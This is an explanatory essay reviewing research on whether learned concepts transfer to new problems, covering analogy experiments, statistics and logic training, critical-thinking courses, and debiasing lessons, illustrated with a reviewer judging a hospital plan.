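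A story can also hinder problem solving. When the general in the story dug a tunnel under the mines, eight out of ten people suggested cutting or inserting a route to the tumour, compared with 43 percent in the other groups, even though the problem states that an operation is impossible. In the booklet experiment, people who had read about the attack on the fortress suggested an average of 1.2 solutions besides the converging rays, compared with 2.1 for people without a story. A reviewer who has just learned one concept may likewise think of fewer other faults in a plan.

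### What happens without the hint

In the fourth experiment, Gick and Holyoak removed the hint for some people. Everyone memorised the fortress story and two others, about wine merchants and identical twins, supposedly for a study of recall. A few minutes later, they all received the radiation problem. Twelve people read that one of the stories might give them a hint, and eleven of them solved the problem. Of the fifteen who did not read this, only three solved the problem. Two of those three gave incomplete solutions and reported that they hadn't considered using the stories, so perhaps only one person in fifteen made the connection unaided.

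The two groups remembered the fortress story about equally well. Gick and Holyoak divided it into 43 statements, of which people with the hint recalled about 32 and people without it about 34. Both groups had learned the story only a few minutes earlier.

The fifth experiment made things easier by using only the fortress story. Some people got a first attempt at the problem without a hint, and then a second attempt with one. The main results of the three experiments that used booklets and the fortress story were:

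| What people had | Number of people | Found the converging rays |
|---|---|---|
| No story | 50 | 8% |
| The story in front of them, and a hint | 47 | 76% |
| Three memorised stories, and a hint | 12 | 92% |
| Three memorised stories, no hint | 15 | 20% |
| One memorised story, no hint | 17 | 41% |
| The same 17 people, after a hint | 17 | 76% |

Another twenty people worked on the radiation problem for ten minutes, memorised the story, and then returned to the problem. They did no better than people who had read the story first, even though most of them already had the unsolved problem in mind when they read it. Two had solved the problem before seeing the story, seven more solved it on their return, and six needed the hint.

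Gentner, Rattermann and Forbus (1993) summarise this research in *The Roles of Similarity in Transfer*. About 10 percent of people solve the ray problem unaided, about 30 percent solve it after reading the army story, and about 75 percent solve it once they learn that the story might be relevant. That hint doesn't explain how an army resembles a ray, so people who succeed after it must already have been able to work out the analogy but hadn't thought to try.

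A rough calculation shows how much this matters. Let m be the share of people who can map the story onto the problem once they think of it, among those who would not have solved the problem anyway. Let n be the share who think of the story without a hint. Then:

with a hint: 0.75 = 0.10 + 0.90 × m, so m = 0.72

without a hint: 0.30 = 0.10 + 0.90 × n × m, so n = 0.31

On these figures, about seven in ten people could use the story, but only about three in ten thought of it. The success rate without a hint would rise only from 30 to 38 percent if everyone could map perfectly and noticing stayed the same, but to 75 percent if everyone noticed and mapping stayed the same. The calculation assumes that people who notice unaided are no better at mapping than the rest. If they are better, even fewer than three in ten noticed.

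The hint may do more than prompt people to notice that a story applies, because it also narrows where they have to look. Gick and Holyoak point out that someone who knows that one of three stories is useful can try each in turn. A reviewer at work has no such shortlist, since the useful lesson could be anything they have learned. The experiments also used small groups and a single target problem. Most participants had studied the story as a memory exercise, so they may have concentrated on its wording and details rather than on the general's method.

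### Why appearance guides memory

People remember many stories. Gentner and colleagues argue that surface features mostly determine which ones come to mind, even though a useful solution depends on deep structure.

Two things can be alike in several ways. Milk is like water in both its properties and its behavior. A gleaming glass tabletop is like water only in appearance. Heat is like water only in its relations, because it flows from one place to another but looks nothing like water. The most important relations are those that connect other relations, such as causes. Two stories in which A causes B and B causes C have the same structure, whatever A, B and C are. If C causes A and A causes B instead, the same events are linked in a different order, so conclusions from one story would not hold in the other.

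In three studies by Gentner and colleagues, people read a large set of stories and later read a second set, in which each story resembled one from the first. Some shared characters and events with the earlier story but not its plot, while others shared the plot but not the characters. The participants wrote down any earlier story that came to mind. This isolated memory better than the radiation problem did, because participants didn't have to solve anything. Gentner and colleagues also had people rate how sound each pair was, meaning how well conclusions drawn from one story would apply to the other.

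People recalled stories chiefly by surface similarity, but judged a match as sound when the stories had the same relational structure. They therefore often recalled stories that they themselves would rate as poor matches and failed to recall better ones they had in memory. In a fourth study, people who had to choose between possible matches could tell them apart by their structure. They had therefore stored the structure, but it had not led them to recall the story.

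Other experiments reviewed by Gentner and colleagues support the same conclusion. Brian Ross taught students principles of probability, illustrating each with its own story line, such as a drunk and some keys. When a test problem reused one of these story lines, students found it easier if the story had illustrated the principle they needed, and harder if it had illustrated a different one. Mark Keane replaced the general with a surgeon in the story that people read before the radiation problem. People recalled the surgeon story much more often, but once they had both the story and the problem in front of them, they mapped either version onto the problem equally well.

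Holyoak and Koh, however, varied both surface and structural similarity and found that the two had about equal influence on whether people thought of the earlier problem. In *Reviving inert knowledge*, Gentner, Loewenstein and colleagues (2009) also acknowledge that people sometimes recall a case from its relations alone, though they conclude that similar characters and settings drive most remindings. People can also misjudge structure. When Stephen Reed asked students how useful one mathematical problem would be for solving another, they sometimes preferred a problem that only looked similar over one that had the same solution, possibly because they knew too little mathematics to see the structure.

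Gentner and colleagues built a computer model of this process called MAC/FAC, short for "many are called but few are chosen". The program first compares the new case with each item in memory, quickly checking how many concepts the two share but not how those concepts are connected. It then compares structure in detail for only the few best candidates, because doing this for every memory would be slow.

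The hospital plan contains suppliers, medicines, orders and delivery dates, while the forty software plans the reviewer learned from contain files, copies and tests. In the first stage, an old memo about hospital catering would score higher than any of the software plans. The software plans would score much higher than the memo in the second stage, but they never reach it. If people's memories work in a similar way, a reviewer can understand irreversibility perfectly well and still recall the catering memo instead of the software plans.

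Searching memory for cases that look similar is usually sensible, because things that look alike often work the same way. Someone who meets an unfamiliar dog does well to remember other dogs. This kind of search fails when a case with the same structure comes from another subject, which is when a general concept would be most useful. Comparing two or more cases while learning a concept can make people less dependent on appearances.

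### A change of setting

Where and when people learn something can also act as cues. Students often learn something in one class and fail to see its relevance in the next, even when the content is the same. In Gick and Holyoak's experiments, people read the story and solved the problem in one session with the same experimenter, which may have made the connection more obvious than it would be in ordinary life.

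In *Context-Dependent Effects on Analogical Transfer* (1986), Spencer and Weisberg tested whether a change of setting affects transfer. Students studied stories with the same solution as the radiation problem, then received the problem either in the same setting or in a different one, during a class. When the setting changed, spontaneous transfer disappeared, even after a short delay.

The 30 percent figure therefore probably reflects favourable conditions, since a reviewer would see the hospital plan weeks after the course, back at the office. But Spencer and Weisberg tested only one puzzle, using stories that participants had studied briefly. Where someone learned a concept may matter less once they have used it for years.

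### Does it count if someone tells you?

Douglas Detterman, a psychologist who studied intelligence, concluded from results like these in *The Case for the Prosecution* (1993) that "reviewers are in almost total agreement that little transfer occurs." He argued that many reported successes were not really transfer, because the experimenters had told participants that the earlier material would help or had made the connection so obvious that they could hardly miss it. Someone who uses a story because the experimenter said to is following an instruction. By this standard, only the 20 percent in Gick and Holyoak's fourth experiment counts as transfer, not the 92 percent.

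Detterman advised teaching people exactly what they need to do, rather than teaching something else and hoping it carries over. This is good advice when the trainer knows what the task will be. If reviewers will only judge hospital plans, forty hospital plans make a better course than forty software plans. But the advice offers little to a trainer who doesn't know what next year's plans will be about.

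Detterman was right that success after a hint is poor evidence that people will use a concept unaided, but such success isn't worthless. The hint in the fourth experiment didn't say which story to use or what an army has to do with a tumour, so people still had to work out the analogy themselves. They also needed the relevant story as well as the hint. In the fifth experiment, ten people went through the same procedure with the story about twins instead of the fortress. One had solved the problem before reading it, and none of the other nine solved it even after the hint.

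Cued use is therefore useful wherever someone can supply the cue. An employer can put a question on a form, such as "Which steps can't we undo, and what must we know before we take them?" A reviewer who has to answer it for every plan no longer has to think of the software when considering the hospital. A colleague or an AI system could also raise the question. But a form covers only the concepts somebody thought to include, and if it lists sixty questions, the reviewer again has to notice which one matters.

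### When reminders don't help

A cue solves the problem only if people can then recall and apply what they learned. *Identifying obstacles to transfer of critical thinking skills* (2021) describes a direct test of this, based on Barnett and Ceci's three-step model of recognising, recalling and applying learned knowledge. The researchers ran the same experiment with 196 psychology students in a laboratory (188 in the analysis) and 104 biology and chemistry students in a classroom (97 in the analysis).

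The students watched a fifteen-minute video about critical thinking and the logic of "if-then" arguments, then practised on four problems with feedback. The lesson focused on belief bias, the tendency to accept an argument because its conclusion is believable. For example, "If it rains, the street gets wet. The street is wet. Therefore it rained" sounds reasonable but is invalid, because someone washing a car could also have made the street wet.

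The students then took three kinds of test. The first used arguments of the practised type with new content. For near transfer, they judged arguments hidden in short news texts. One text stated that if a country develops a vaccine against a virus, the risk from that virus is higher there than elsewhere. It then reported that the Netherlands had developed an HIV vaccine, and concluded that the risk of HIV was higher there. The conclusion is hard to believe, but it follows from the two statements.

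In the far-transfer problems, students had to test a rule. In one problem, the rule was "if there are indications of an unnatural death, autopsy will be conducted", and students had to choose which of four medical files to open to check it. Each file showed either the cause of death or whether there had been an autopsy. The correct choices are the files marked "unnatural death" and "no autopsy", because only these could reveal an unnatural death without an autopsy. Many people choose the file marked "autopsy" instead, but nothing in it could break the rule.

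Before the near- and far-transfer problems, the researchers randomly divided the students into four groups. One group got no help. Another got a reminder with each problem that the rules of logic from the lesson would help. A third got the reminder and first wrote down all the rules they could remember. The last got the reminder and a printed sheet of the rules. If students had failed to notice that the lesson applied, all three kinds of help should have raised their scores. If they had noticed but forgotten the rules, the printed sheet should have helped most. If they couldn't apply the rules, none of the help should have made much difference.

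None of it did. In both experiments, the four groups did not differ significantly on either kind of transfer. Average scores did rise between the test before the lesson and the test after it, as a percentage of the maximum:

| Test | Laboratory, before | Laboratory, after | Classroom, before | Classroom, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Practised type of argument | 42% | 65% | 38% | 65% |
| News texts (near transfer) | 25% | 61% | 22% | 52% |
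| Checking a rule (far transfer) | 17% | 35% | 17% | 36% |

The study had no group without a lesson, so some of these gains may have come from taking a similar test twice. After the lesson, students still missed almost two thirds of the marks on the far-transfer problems, even though about a quarter of them had the rules on a sheet beside them.

The file problem shows why the rules alone may not be enough. One rule on the sheet is that "not p" follows from "if p then q" and "not q". To use it, a student has to map the file marked "no autopsy" onto "not q". They also have to turn the rule around, because the lesson taught them to judge whether a conclusion follows, while the new problem requires them to work out what evidence would prove a rule false. A reminder does not provide this mapping or adaptation.

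This result is compatible with Gick and Holyoak's finding that a hint made an enormous difference, because even the students who got no help here had good reason to think that the lesson applied. They had just had a lesson in critical thinking, the video had ended by mentioning that its principles apply to other reasoning tasks, and the test followed within the same session. The experiment mainly shows that noticing a concept's relevance isn't always enough, and it provides little evidence about how often people notice it at work.

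Recall may also have mattered. Among the laboratory students who wrote down the rules from memory, those who remembered more did better on the transfer problems, with correlations of 0.41 for near transfer and 0.34 for far transfer. But better students might both remember more and reason better, and the classroom data were less consistent. The experiments were also too small to rule out a modest benefit from the printed rules, with only a 47 percent chance of detecting a small effect in the laboratory and a 25 percent chance in the classroom.

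The two sets of experiments probably differ because of what people had to carry over. The fortress story contains a single idea that people can apply in one move once they think of it. The logic lesson contained four argument forms, and each file problem required all of them. The concept of irreversibility seems more like the fortress story, since its central idea fits in a sentence. But judging whether a particular step is irreversible can require knowledge of suppliers, contracts and factories, which a reminder doesn't provide.

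### A new lock that looks like the old one

People do much better when the new problem obviously belongs with the old ones. In *Human Causal Transfer* (Edmonds, Kubricht and colleagues, 2018), 240 students tried to escape from a virtual room by working out which levers unlocked the door. Each room had seven levers, but only three or four did anything. Students had thirty attempts to find every combination that worked, and in each attempt they could move two levers and then push the door.

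The locks had one of two structures. In a common-cause lock, one particular lever has to move first, and any of the other working levers can then unlock the door. In a common-effect lock, any of several levers can move first, but one particular lever has to move last. Some students solved six locks with three working levers and then met a new lock with four. The working levers changed position from room to room, so memorizing their positions didn't help. The order in which the different kinds of lever had to move stayed the same.

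*Grounding Before Generalizing* (Xiang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) gives the exact figures from these data. Untrained students needed an average of 20.7 attempts to find all the combinations of a four-lever lock, and 35 percent did not find them all within the limit. Students who had trained on smaller locks with the same structure needed 13.9, a difference of 0.71 standard deviations. They also found their first combination sooner, after 5.0 attempts compared with 9.0, so they must have begun with a better idea of what to try.

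Part of this gain could be ordinary practice. After six rooms, students know how to move the levers and that the white ones never do anything. Edmonds and colleagues could separate practice from knowledge of the structure because they had trained other students on locks of the opposite type. These students had just as much practice but did worse on the new lock. Calculated from the published statistics, the advantage of training on the matching structure is a Hedges' g of 0.58 for common-cause locks and 0.95 for common-effect locks. The students with matching training had therefore learned something about how the locks worked and used it on a larger lock they had never seen.

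Participants had to map the structure they had learned onto new levers and adapt it to an extra one, but they hardly had to notice that it applied. The new lock appeared on the same screen a few minutes after the last one, with the same robot arm and the same door to open, so nobody needed a hint that the previous rooms might be relevant. For the reviewer, the equivalent would be a forty-first software plan with one more step than the other forty.

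## What courses in statistics, logic and critical thinking carry over

People in the fortress experiments spent only a few minutes on the idea they needed and saw it in a single story. Students in a statistics, logic or critical thinking course spend longer on a rule and usually see it applied to several subjects, so they may be more likely to use it on problems outside the course.

In the 1980s the psychologist Richard Nisbett and colleagues at the University of Michigan argued that such teaching can work because people already hold rough versions of some abstract rules. Someone who has never studied statistics will still trust a friend who has eaten at a restaurant thirty times over a friend who went once. This is a rough use of the law of large numbers, the rule that a larger random sample is likely to be closer to the whole population. If people hold this rule in an abstract form, a teacher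 can sharpen it once and improve their reasoning about every subject. This argument revives part of the doctrine of formal discipline, but applies it to particular rules rather than to the mind as a whole.

People use the rule more often for some subjects than for others. In earlier research by Nisbett's group, the great majority used statistical ideas on problems about lotteries, slightly more than half on problems about sport or school results, and about a quarter on problems about personal impressions, such as which of two college courses to take. People may have one general rule but often fail to see that it applies. Or they may have separate rules of thumb for lotteries and for sport, each learned from experience with that subject, in which case lessons about sport should improve their reasoning about sport and little else.

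### Gumballs and slot machines

In *The Effects of Statistical Training on Thinking about Everyday Problems*, Fong, Krantz and Nisbett (1986) tested these possibilities in four experiments. The first had 347 adults and high-school students from New Jersey. One group read four pages about sampling and then watched an experimenter draw gumballs from a glass urn in which 70 percent were blue and 30 percent red. Samples of one gumball reflected these proportions poorly, samples of four reflected them better, and samples of 25 reflected them best.

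Another group studied three worked examples instead. In one, a ballet company's director notices that dancers who audition brilliantly usually turn out only somewhat better than the rest, and concludes that they are afraid of success. The model answer is that an audition is a small sample of a dancer's movements, so a brilliant audition is often a lucky one. A third group had both the gumballs and the examples. Of two comparison groups, one had no training and the other read only a one-sentence definition of the law and a brief example about opinion polls.

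Everyone then wrote answers to 18 everyday problems. The law of large numbers applied to 15 of them: five about obvious chance, five about measurable things such as car repairs or sport, and five about personal impressions. In one chance problem, an old man who has played two slot machines for years tells a traveller called Keith that the left one gives an even chance of winning and the right one is fixed so that players usually lose. Keith plays each for a couple of minutes, loses on the left, wins on the right, and decides that the old man is wrong. Participants had to comment on Keith's reasoning.

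An answer scored 1 if it used no statistical idea, for example if it said only that the old man might be lying. It scored 2 if it mentioned luck or chance without using the idea properly. To score 3, it had to apply the law correctly, for example by pointing out that Keith had played a handful of times and the old man for years. When four coders scored the same 300 answers, all four agreed on 86 percent of them. The results were as follows, with the last column calculated by multiplying the two before it:

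| Training | Answers that used a statistical idea | Share of those that used it well | Good statistical answers, out of all answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42% | 54% | 23% |
| One-sentence definition | 44% | 58% | 25% |
| Gumballs | 56% | 67% | 37% |
| Worked examples | 54% | 66% | 35% |
| Gumballs and worked examples | 64% | 71% | 46% |

A session of about 25 minutes doubled the share of good answers, though that share stayed below half. All three worked examples were about measurable things, but people who studied them improved just as much on problems about chance and about personal impressions.

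The second experiment tested this more thoroughly, with 166 students. All three trained groups saw the gumball demonstration, and each then studied a different kind of example. Students used statistical ideas in 72 percent of their answers after studying examples about chance, 81 percent after examples about measurable things and 79 percent after examples about personal impressions, compared with 53 percent for untrained students. Again, studying one kind of problem gave no special advantage on that kind. Students who had studied chance examples used statistics less often on the chance problems than the other trained students did.

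In both experiments, the kind of problem strongly affected how often people used a statistical idea but had little effect on how well they used it. In the first, 75 percent of answers to problems about chance were statistical, compared with 33 percent of answers to problems about personal impressions. This fits the results with the radiation problem, where most people could apply the story once they thought of it.

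Training can also make people overuse a rule. Some problems made it easy to complain of a small sample when the sample was large. In the first experiment, training made little or no difference to this error on four of the seven problems where it could occur. On the other three, the error rate was about 16 percent among trained people and 10 percent among untrained people.

### What the scores leave out

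The trained groups' test booklets told them that the law of large numbers might be useful for many of the problems, a hint that a reviewer at work would not have. The hint can't explain the whole gain, because people who had read only the definition did no better when encouraged to use the law. But no group had the training without the hint, so these two experiments can't show how often trained people would have thought of the law unaided.

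Fong and colleagues mention other limits. They tested people straight after the lesson. Their three kinds of problem were also very broad, so they might have found less transfer between narrower subject areas. And they deliberately chose problems that some untrained people already answer statistically. Even for personal impressions, untrained people gave statistical answers slightly more than 20 percent of the time.

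The scoring also rewards use of the taught idea rather than good judgment. Suspecting the old man of lying is sensible, but it earns the lowest score. One of the model answers is also doubtful. In a study of 110 baseball players, 68 percent played better after they married, and the answer concludes that marriage improves performance because the sample is large. But young players may improve with experience whether or not they marry, and even a larger sample couldn't rule that out without unmarried players for comparison.

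In Neilens's *Training and Dual Processes in Human Thinking* (2005), participants evaluated arguments that agreed or conflicted with their beliefs. After a lesson on the law of large numbers, their written explanations improved and no longer favoured conclusions they already believed, but their beliefs still influenced their quick ratings of argument strength. If the same holds for reviewers, training could improve the reasons they write on a form more than their decision to accept or reject a plan.

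### A telephone survey about sport

In their third experiment, Fong and colleagues asked people with different amounts of statistical education why a businesswoman is usually disappointed when she returns to restaurants where her first meal was excellent. A statistical answer is that few restaurants serve only excellent meals, so she was probably lucky the first time. Only 5 percent of students without a statistics course gave this kind of answer, compared with 80 percent of scientists at a research laboratory.

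In another version, a businessman in Japan can't read the menu and chooses his meals by dropping a pencil on it. With this reminder of chance, the share of untrained students who gave statistical answers rose from 5 to 50 percent. But only about a tenth of their statistical answers were good, compared with almost 80 percent of the scientists'. The reminder made people think of the rule but didn't improve their understanding of it. The scientists' better understanding may not have come from their courses alone, since they probably also differed from the students in general ability.

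The fourth experiment is the best evidence that a course can change reasoning outside the classroom. Fong and colleagues randomly chose some of the men in an introductory statistics course to telephone in the first week and others in the last, and reached 193 of them. The caller said she was surveying students' opinions on sport, and nobody voiced suspicion that the survey was about statistics.

One question was why the winner of baseball's Rookie of the Year award, given to the best new player, usually does worse the next season. A good answer is that performance varies from year to year, and the winner has just had an exceptional year. Another question was why the leading batting average is around .450 two weeks into the season, although nobody has ever finished a season that high.

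| Question | Statistical answers, first week | Statistical answers, last week | Good answers, first week | Good answers, last week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rookie of the Year | 16% | 37% | 2% | 14% |
| Batting average | 50% | 70% | 12% | 35% |

Nobody had told these students that statistics would help, so the transfer was spontaneous. Self-selection can't easily explain it, because both groups had chosen the same course and the timing of each student's call was random. However, the study had no comparison group taking a different course, and the later calls came while statistics was still fresh in students' minds.

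The benefit was also limited. After a semester, 63 percent of the students still gave no statistical explanation for the rookies' decline. The course made no difference on two other questions, one that asked which kind of tie-break a better squash player should choose and one that asked students to criticize a large study of marriage and athletes' performance. Fong and colleagues had no explanation for these failures.

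### Two weeks later

Fong and Nisbett (1991) tested how delay affects transfer in *Immediate and Delayed Transfer of Training Effects in Statistical Reasoning*. They taught students the law of large numbers with examples from one of two fairly narrow subjects, sport or ability tests. Each student then took a test on either the subject they had studied or the other one, either immediately or two weeks later.

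On the immediate test, students tested on the other subject did about as well as those tested on the one they had studied. After two weeks, performance had held steady on the studied subject but declined on the other. Trained students still did better than untrained ones on the other subject, so some of the general benefit had lasted.

The rule was probably no longer fresh in students' minds after two weeks, so something had to remind them of it. A question about a batting average can remind someone who learned the rule from sport, but a question about an ability test is less likely to. A trainer who tests reviewers on the day of the course might therefore find them equally good at assessing software plans and hospital plans, and wrongly conclude that the subject of the examples didn't matter.

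### Two years of graduate school

Graduate students use the rules of their field for years, so they might retain them better. In *The Effects of Graduate Training on Reasoning*, Lehman, Lempert and Nisbett (1988) tested law, medicine, psychology and chemistry students at the University of Michigan at the start of their first year and again at the start of their third. The researchers expected training in each field to improve the kinds of reasoning used in it. Psychology and medicine deal with uncertain events that have several possible causes, law deals with permissions and obligations, and the early years of chemistry involve little of either.

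One part of the test covered statistics and research methods. In a typical question, a mayor defends an unpopular police chief by saying that crime has fallen by 12 percent since the chief took office. Students had to choose the fact that most weakened this defence. The correct answer was that crime had fallen by 18 percent in the two most similar cities nearby. In another part, students were given "if-then" problems and had to decide what evidence would show that someone had broken a rule.

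The table shows the average gain over two years, divided by the standard deviation of the individual gains. These figures were calculated from the published test statistics. They are not comparable with Hedges' g, which divides by the standard deviation of the scores instead.

| Field | Students tested twice | Statistics and methods | If-then problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychology | 24 | 1.10 | 0.47 |
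| Medicine | 87 | 0.33 | 0.35 |
| Law | 77 | 0.13 (not significant) | 0.33 |
| Chemistry | 18 | not significant | not significant |

Lehman and colleagues compared each student with their own earlier score, and students in the four fields had started at similar levels in both kinds of reasoning, so better statistical reasoning at the start is unlikely to explain the psychology students' gains. Practice with the test is not a good explanation either, since 129 medical students who took it twice about six weeks apart did not improve. All four fields showed similar small gains in verbal reasoning, so psychology students did not simply become better at tests in general. But students chose their field rather than being randomly assigned to it, so people drawn to psychology might have learned more about statistics anyway.

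The results for chemistry are less informative. Of the 31 chemistry students who took the first test, 18 were still enrolled two years later. With so few students, the study had only about a one-in-four chance of detecting a gain as large as the law students' on the if-then problems. The differences between the fields were statistically significant on statistics and methods but not on the if-then problems.

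A replication at the University of California, Los Angeles, compared first-year with third-year students and succeeded only partly. The psychology students' advantage was smaller, so Lehman and colleagues divided them by branch. In the social branches, such as clinical and developmental psychology, third-year students scored 64 percent on statistics and methods, compared with 41 percent for first-year students. In the branches closer to natural science, such as physiological psychology, third-year students scored 36 percent, compared with 47 percent for first-year students. Lehman and colleagues suggest that the social branches give students more practice in applying statistics to everyday events. That is plausible, but they divided the students after seeing the weaker result, and the groups had between 8 and 17 people.

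The test's multiple-choice format also made it easier to notice that a rule applied. When Fong and colleagues asked students by telephone about early-season batting averages, the students had to think of chance themselves. Lehman and colleagues asked the same question but offered five explanations, including that the high average "may be just a lucky fluke". Someone who would never have thought of luck might still recognise it as the best answer. The study therefore shows that graduate training helps people recognise a statistical explanation, but it did not measure how often they would produce one.

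### Four cards and a course in logic

Logic seems even more general than statistics, since its rules hold for any subject. In 1966, the psychologist Peter Wason devised a test of logical reasoning called the selection task. Participants see four cards showing A, B, 4 and 7, and are told that each card has a letter on one side and a number on the other. The rule is "If a card has an A on one side, it has a 4 on the other." Participants must say which cards they need to turn over to find out whether the rule is true.

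As with the autopsy files, the answer is the two cards that could break the rule: the A, which might not have a 4 on its back, and the 7, which might have an A. Many people choose the 4, but any letter on its back would fit the rule, because cards without an A can also have a 4.

People find it much easier to check that every sales receipt for more than $20 has a signature on the back. They look at the large receipts and the unsigned ones, which correspond to the A and the 7. Familiarity with shops can't be the whole explanation. In 1985 Patricia Cheng and Keith Holyoak gave people a rule with no familiar content, which required anyone who takes "action A" to first satisfy "precondition P". About 60 percent solved this version, compared with about 20 percent for the cards. Recognising the rule as a permission seems to be enough, because people already know how to catch someone who breaks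 one, by checking those who have acted and those who haven't met the condition.

Cheng, Holyoak, Nisbett and Oliver (1986) used this idea to explain why logic lessons do so little to improve performance on the selection task. According to Lehman and colleagues, the 1986 study found that neither an intensive session on "if-then" rules nor a whole course in logic improved performance. A brief lesson on obligations did, particularly when people could understand the problem as one about an obligation. For example, if an operator must stop any machine that reports a fault, an inspector should check the machines that reported a fault and the machines that kept running. People already have a rough version of this procedure, and a lesson can refine it. The logician's "if p then q" covers obligations, causes and arbitrary cards, but Cheng and colleagues argued that people rarely reason with a rule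 that general, which leaves a logic lesson little to build on.

Later results suggest this is too pessimistic about logic. When Neilens tested similar lessons, the logic lesson did help, but only with arbitrary problems like the cards, while lessons on obligations and permissions also helped with meaningful ones. All the lessons worked better for people of higher ability. Stenning (1995), in *Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Graphical and Sentential Logic Teaching*, found significant transfer from undergraduate logic courses to a range of verbal reasoning problems. In *Impact of Logic Training on the Syllogism Reasoning of College Students*, training made students more accurate at judging syllogisms, which are short arguments with two premises and a conclusion, but they were still less accurate when logic conflicted with their beliefs. Logic courses therefore seem to help mostly with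 problems that look like logic exercises.

### General courses in critical thinking

Courses in critical thinking combine several such rules and teach students to question claims, weigh evidence and judge arguments. The largest review of them is a 2015 meta-analysis by Philip Abrami and colleagues, which Clearing House Unterricht's *Critical thinking as an instructional goal* (2023) summarises for teachers. Abrami and colleagues found 867 relevant studies from 1930 to 2009 and based their main result on 341 of the better ones. These included true experiments and quasi-experiments, which compare groups without random assignment.

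The courses improved general critical thinking by an average of g = 0.30, so the average student who took one did better than about 62 percent of the comparison group. For critical thinking about the subject of the lessons, the effect was 0.57, which puts the average student above about 72 percent of the comparison group. Both effects are well above the uncorrected average of 0.12 for far transfer from brain training, but the comparison favours the courses because their tests are much closer to what they teach.

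The general results came from standardised tests. In a typical one, the Watson-Glaser test, people read short passages and judge, for example, whether a conclusion follows. Outside experts write these tests, so a teacher can't easily design one to suit the course. But students who have spent a term judging arguments are then tested on judging more arguments, with instructions to look for flaws. In Barnett and Ceci's terms, the subject matter changes, but the purpose of the task and the form of the material hardly change.

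Some of the best results come from tests that are even closer to the training. Clearing House Unterricht describes a study with more than 900 students in twelfth-grade chemistry classes, some of whom learned a system for classifying questions and constructing complex ones. Later, all of the students read about topics such as a chocolate diet and a toxin in apple juice, and had to ask critical questions. The trained students did far better on these new topics, but the task was exactly what they had practised.

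The average benefit was similar for courses that lasted an hour and courses that lasted more than a semester. Longer courses would probably help more if students were gradually building a general ability. Students may instead learn a few useful principles quickly, though courses of different lengths also differ in other ways. Teaching worked best when students first learned the principles explicitly and then applied them to concrete topics. Similarly, people in the first experiment on the law of large numbers did best with both the gumballs and the worked examples.

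The psychologist Daniel Willingham, in *How Can Educators Teach Critical Thinking?* (American Educator, 2020), criticises evaluations of thinking programmes for usually testing people on the kind of task they practised. When researchers did test for transfer, he writes, the benefits were "absent or modest and quick to fade". He recommends teaching the kinds of critical thinking that each subject needs, with three to five years of practice for skills that students should keep.

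Newer reviews have not found much stronger evidence. In *A Critical Analysis of Critical Thinking Interventions in Higher Education*, Schoute and Alexander (2025) examined 45 studies published between 2010 and 2023. They found that the studies' tests often did not match the studies' own definitions of critical thinking, and that missing details made it doubtful whether the teaching had caused the reported gains. In *Easier Said Than Taught*, a narrative review of 31 sources, Yang (2026) concludes that near transfer is common but far transfer is elusive. The review does not combine the sources' results statistically.

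Two studies that Yang describes suggest that critical thinking learned in science courses carries over to other scientific work but not to everyday problems. In one, students in a physics laboratory course repeatedly compared their data with a theoretical model and decided how to improve their experiments. They became 12 times as likely as other students to propose or make improvements, and the effect persisted in a different laboratory course the following year. In the other, students in Ethiopia had eight weeks of physics lessons that included critical thinking. Those whose teachers explicitly pointed out the thinking skills did better on a test of far transfer within the sciences, but they were no better than the other students at thinking critically about everyday problems.

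### Rules that travel and the prompts they need

The rules that carried over best were the law of large numbers, the need for a fair comparison, and the way to check an obligation or permission. People use rough versions of all three before they are taught them, and each gives them something specific to look at, such as the size of a sample or the machines that kept running. The logician's conditional is more general than any of these but carried over less, so a more abstract rule doesn't necessarily transfer more widely.

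Whether people use even a suitable rule depends heavily on prompting. With a hint and an immediate test, trained people used the law of large numbers as readily in new subject areas as in the one they had studied. Without a hint, a semester's course raised the use of statistics by about 20 percentage points on two survey questions and not at all on two others. These results come from different people and problems, so comparing them doesn't measure the effect of the hint. But they make it unsafe to predict unprompted use at work from a test in which people are told which rule to use.

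Irreversibility seems to be the kind of rule that transfers to new tasks. People who have never been taught it keep a receipt until they know the shoes fit. A course could build on this habit by teaching people to ask what a plan will leave them unable to undo, and what they still won't know at that point. The experiments on statistics suggest that reviewers could apply this question to the hospital plan if told it might be relevant, and that some would do so unprompted.

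The effect of training is harder to predict for a concept that reviewers don't already hold in some rough form. Fong and colleagues left out problems that untrained people almost never treat statistically, and warn that brief training may not help with such problems.

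## Whether training against biased judgment works outside the lesson

Lessons against biased judgment, which psychologists call debiasing, have to change a habit that people don't notice in themselves, whereas a statistics course gives people a rule they can apply to a problem. A cognitive bias is a systematic tendency to judge in a way that conflicts with facts, logic or statistics. Confirmation bias, for example, is the tendency to look for and favour evidence that supports what one already believes. A reviewer who likes the hospital plan may check that the new supplier is cheaper and has good references, but never ask what happens if its first delivery is late.

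In *Debiasing Decisions* (2015), Morewedge, Yoon and colleagues built their lessons from four procedures that the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff proposed in 1982. The trainer describes the bias, explains which way it pushes people's judgments, gives trainees feedback on their own answers, and coaches them through further practice with a strategy against the bias. A common strategy, "consider the opposite", is to ask why one's first judgment could be wrong. For example, someone reviewing a hospital's new plan might try to explain how the hospital could run out of a medicine under it.

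Real decisions contain no sign that a bias is at work, and people tend to think they are less biased than their peers (the bias blind spot). *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field* (Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge, 2019) describes two objections to debiasing. The first, which it attributes to the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, is that trained people may correct a bias when prompted but not in ordinary life. The second is that training may make decisions worse by disrupting rules of thumb that usually work. To answer Kahneman's objection, researchers need a test whose purpose people don't suspect.

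### A detective game and a video

Morewedge and colleagues compared two kinds of lesson for an agency that funds research for the US intelligence services. One was a computer game, about an hour long, in which players searched for a missing neighbour and made decisions on limited evidence. After each of three levels, experts explained the biases, and players saw how biased their own decisions had been and practised on further problems. The other was a half-hour video in which a narrator defined the same biases, actors demonstrated them, and viewers learned strategies against them. The video gave no feedback or practice.

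In the first experiment, 243 people in Pittsburgh took a test of three biases, played the game or watched the video, and took a similar test straight afterwards. Eight weeks later, 196 of them took a third test online. The second experiment used a new game and video about three other biases. It had 238 participants, of whom 192 took the final test after twelve weeks. The table shows how much bias fell compared with the first test, as an effect size:

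| Bias | Game, same day | Game, final test | Video, same day | Video, final test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bias blind spot | 0.98 | 0.89 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Confirmation bias | 1.09 | 0.58 | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| Blaming personality for behaviour that the situation explains | 1.12 | 0.72 | 0.38 | 0.52 |
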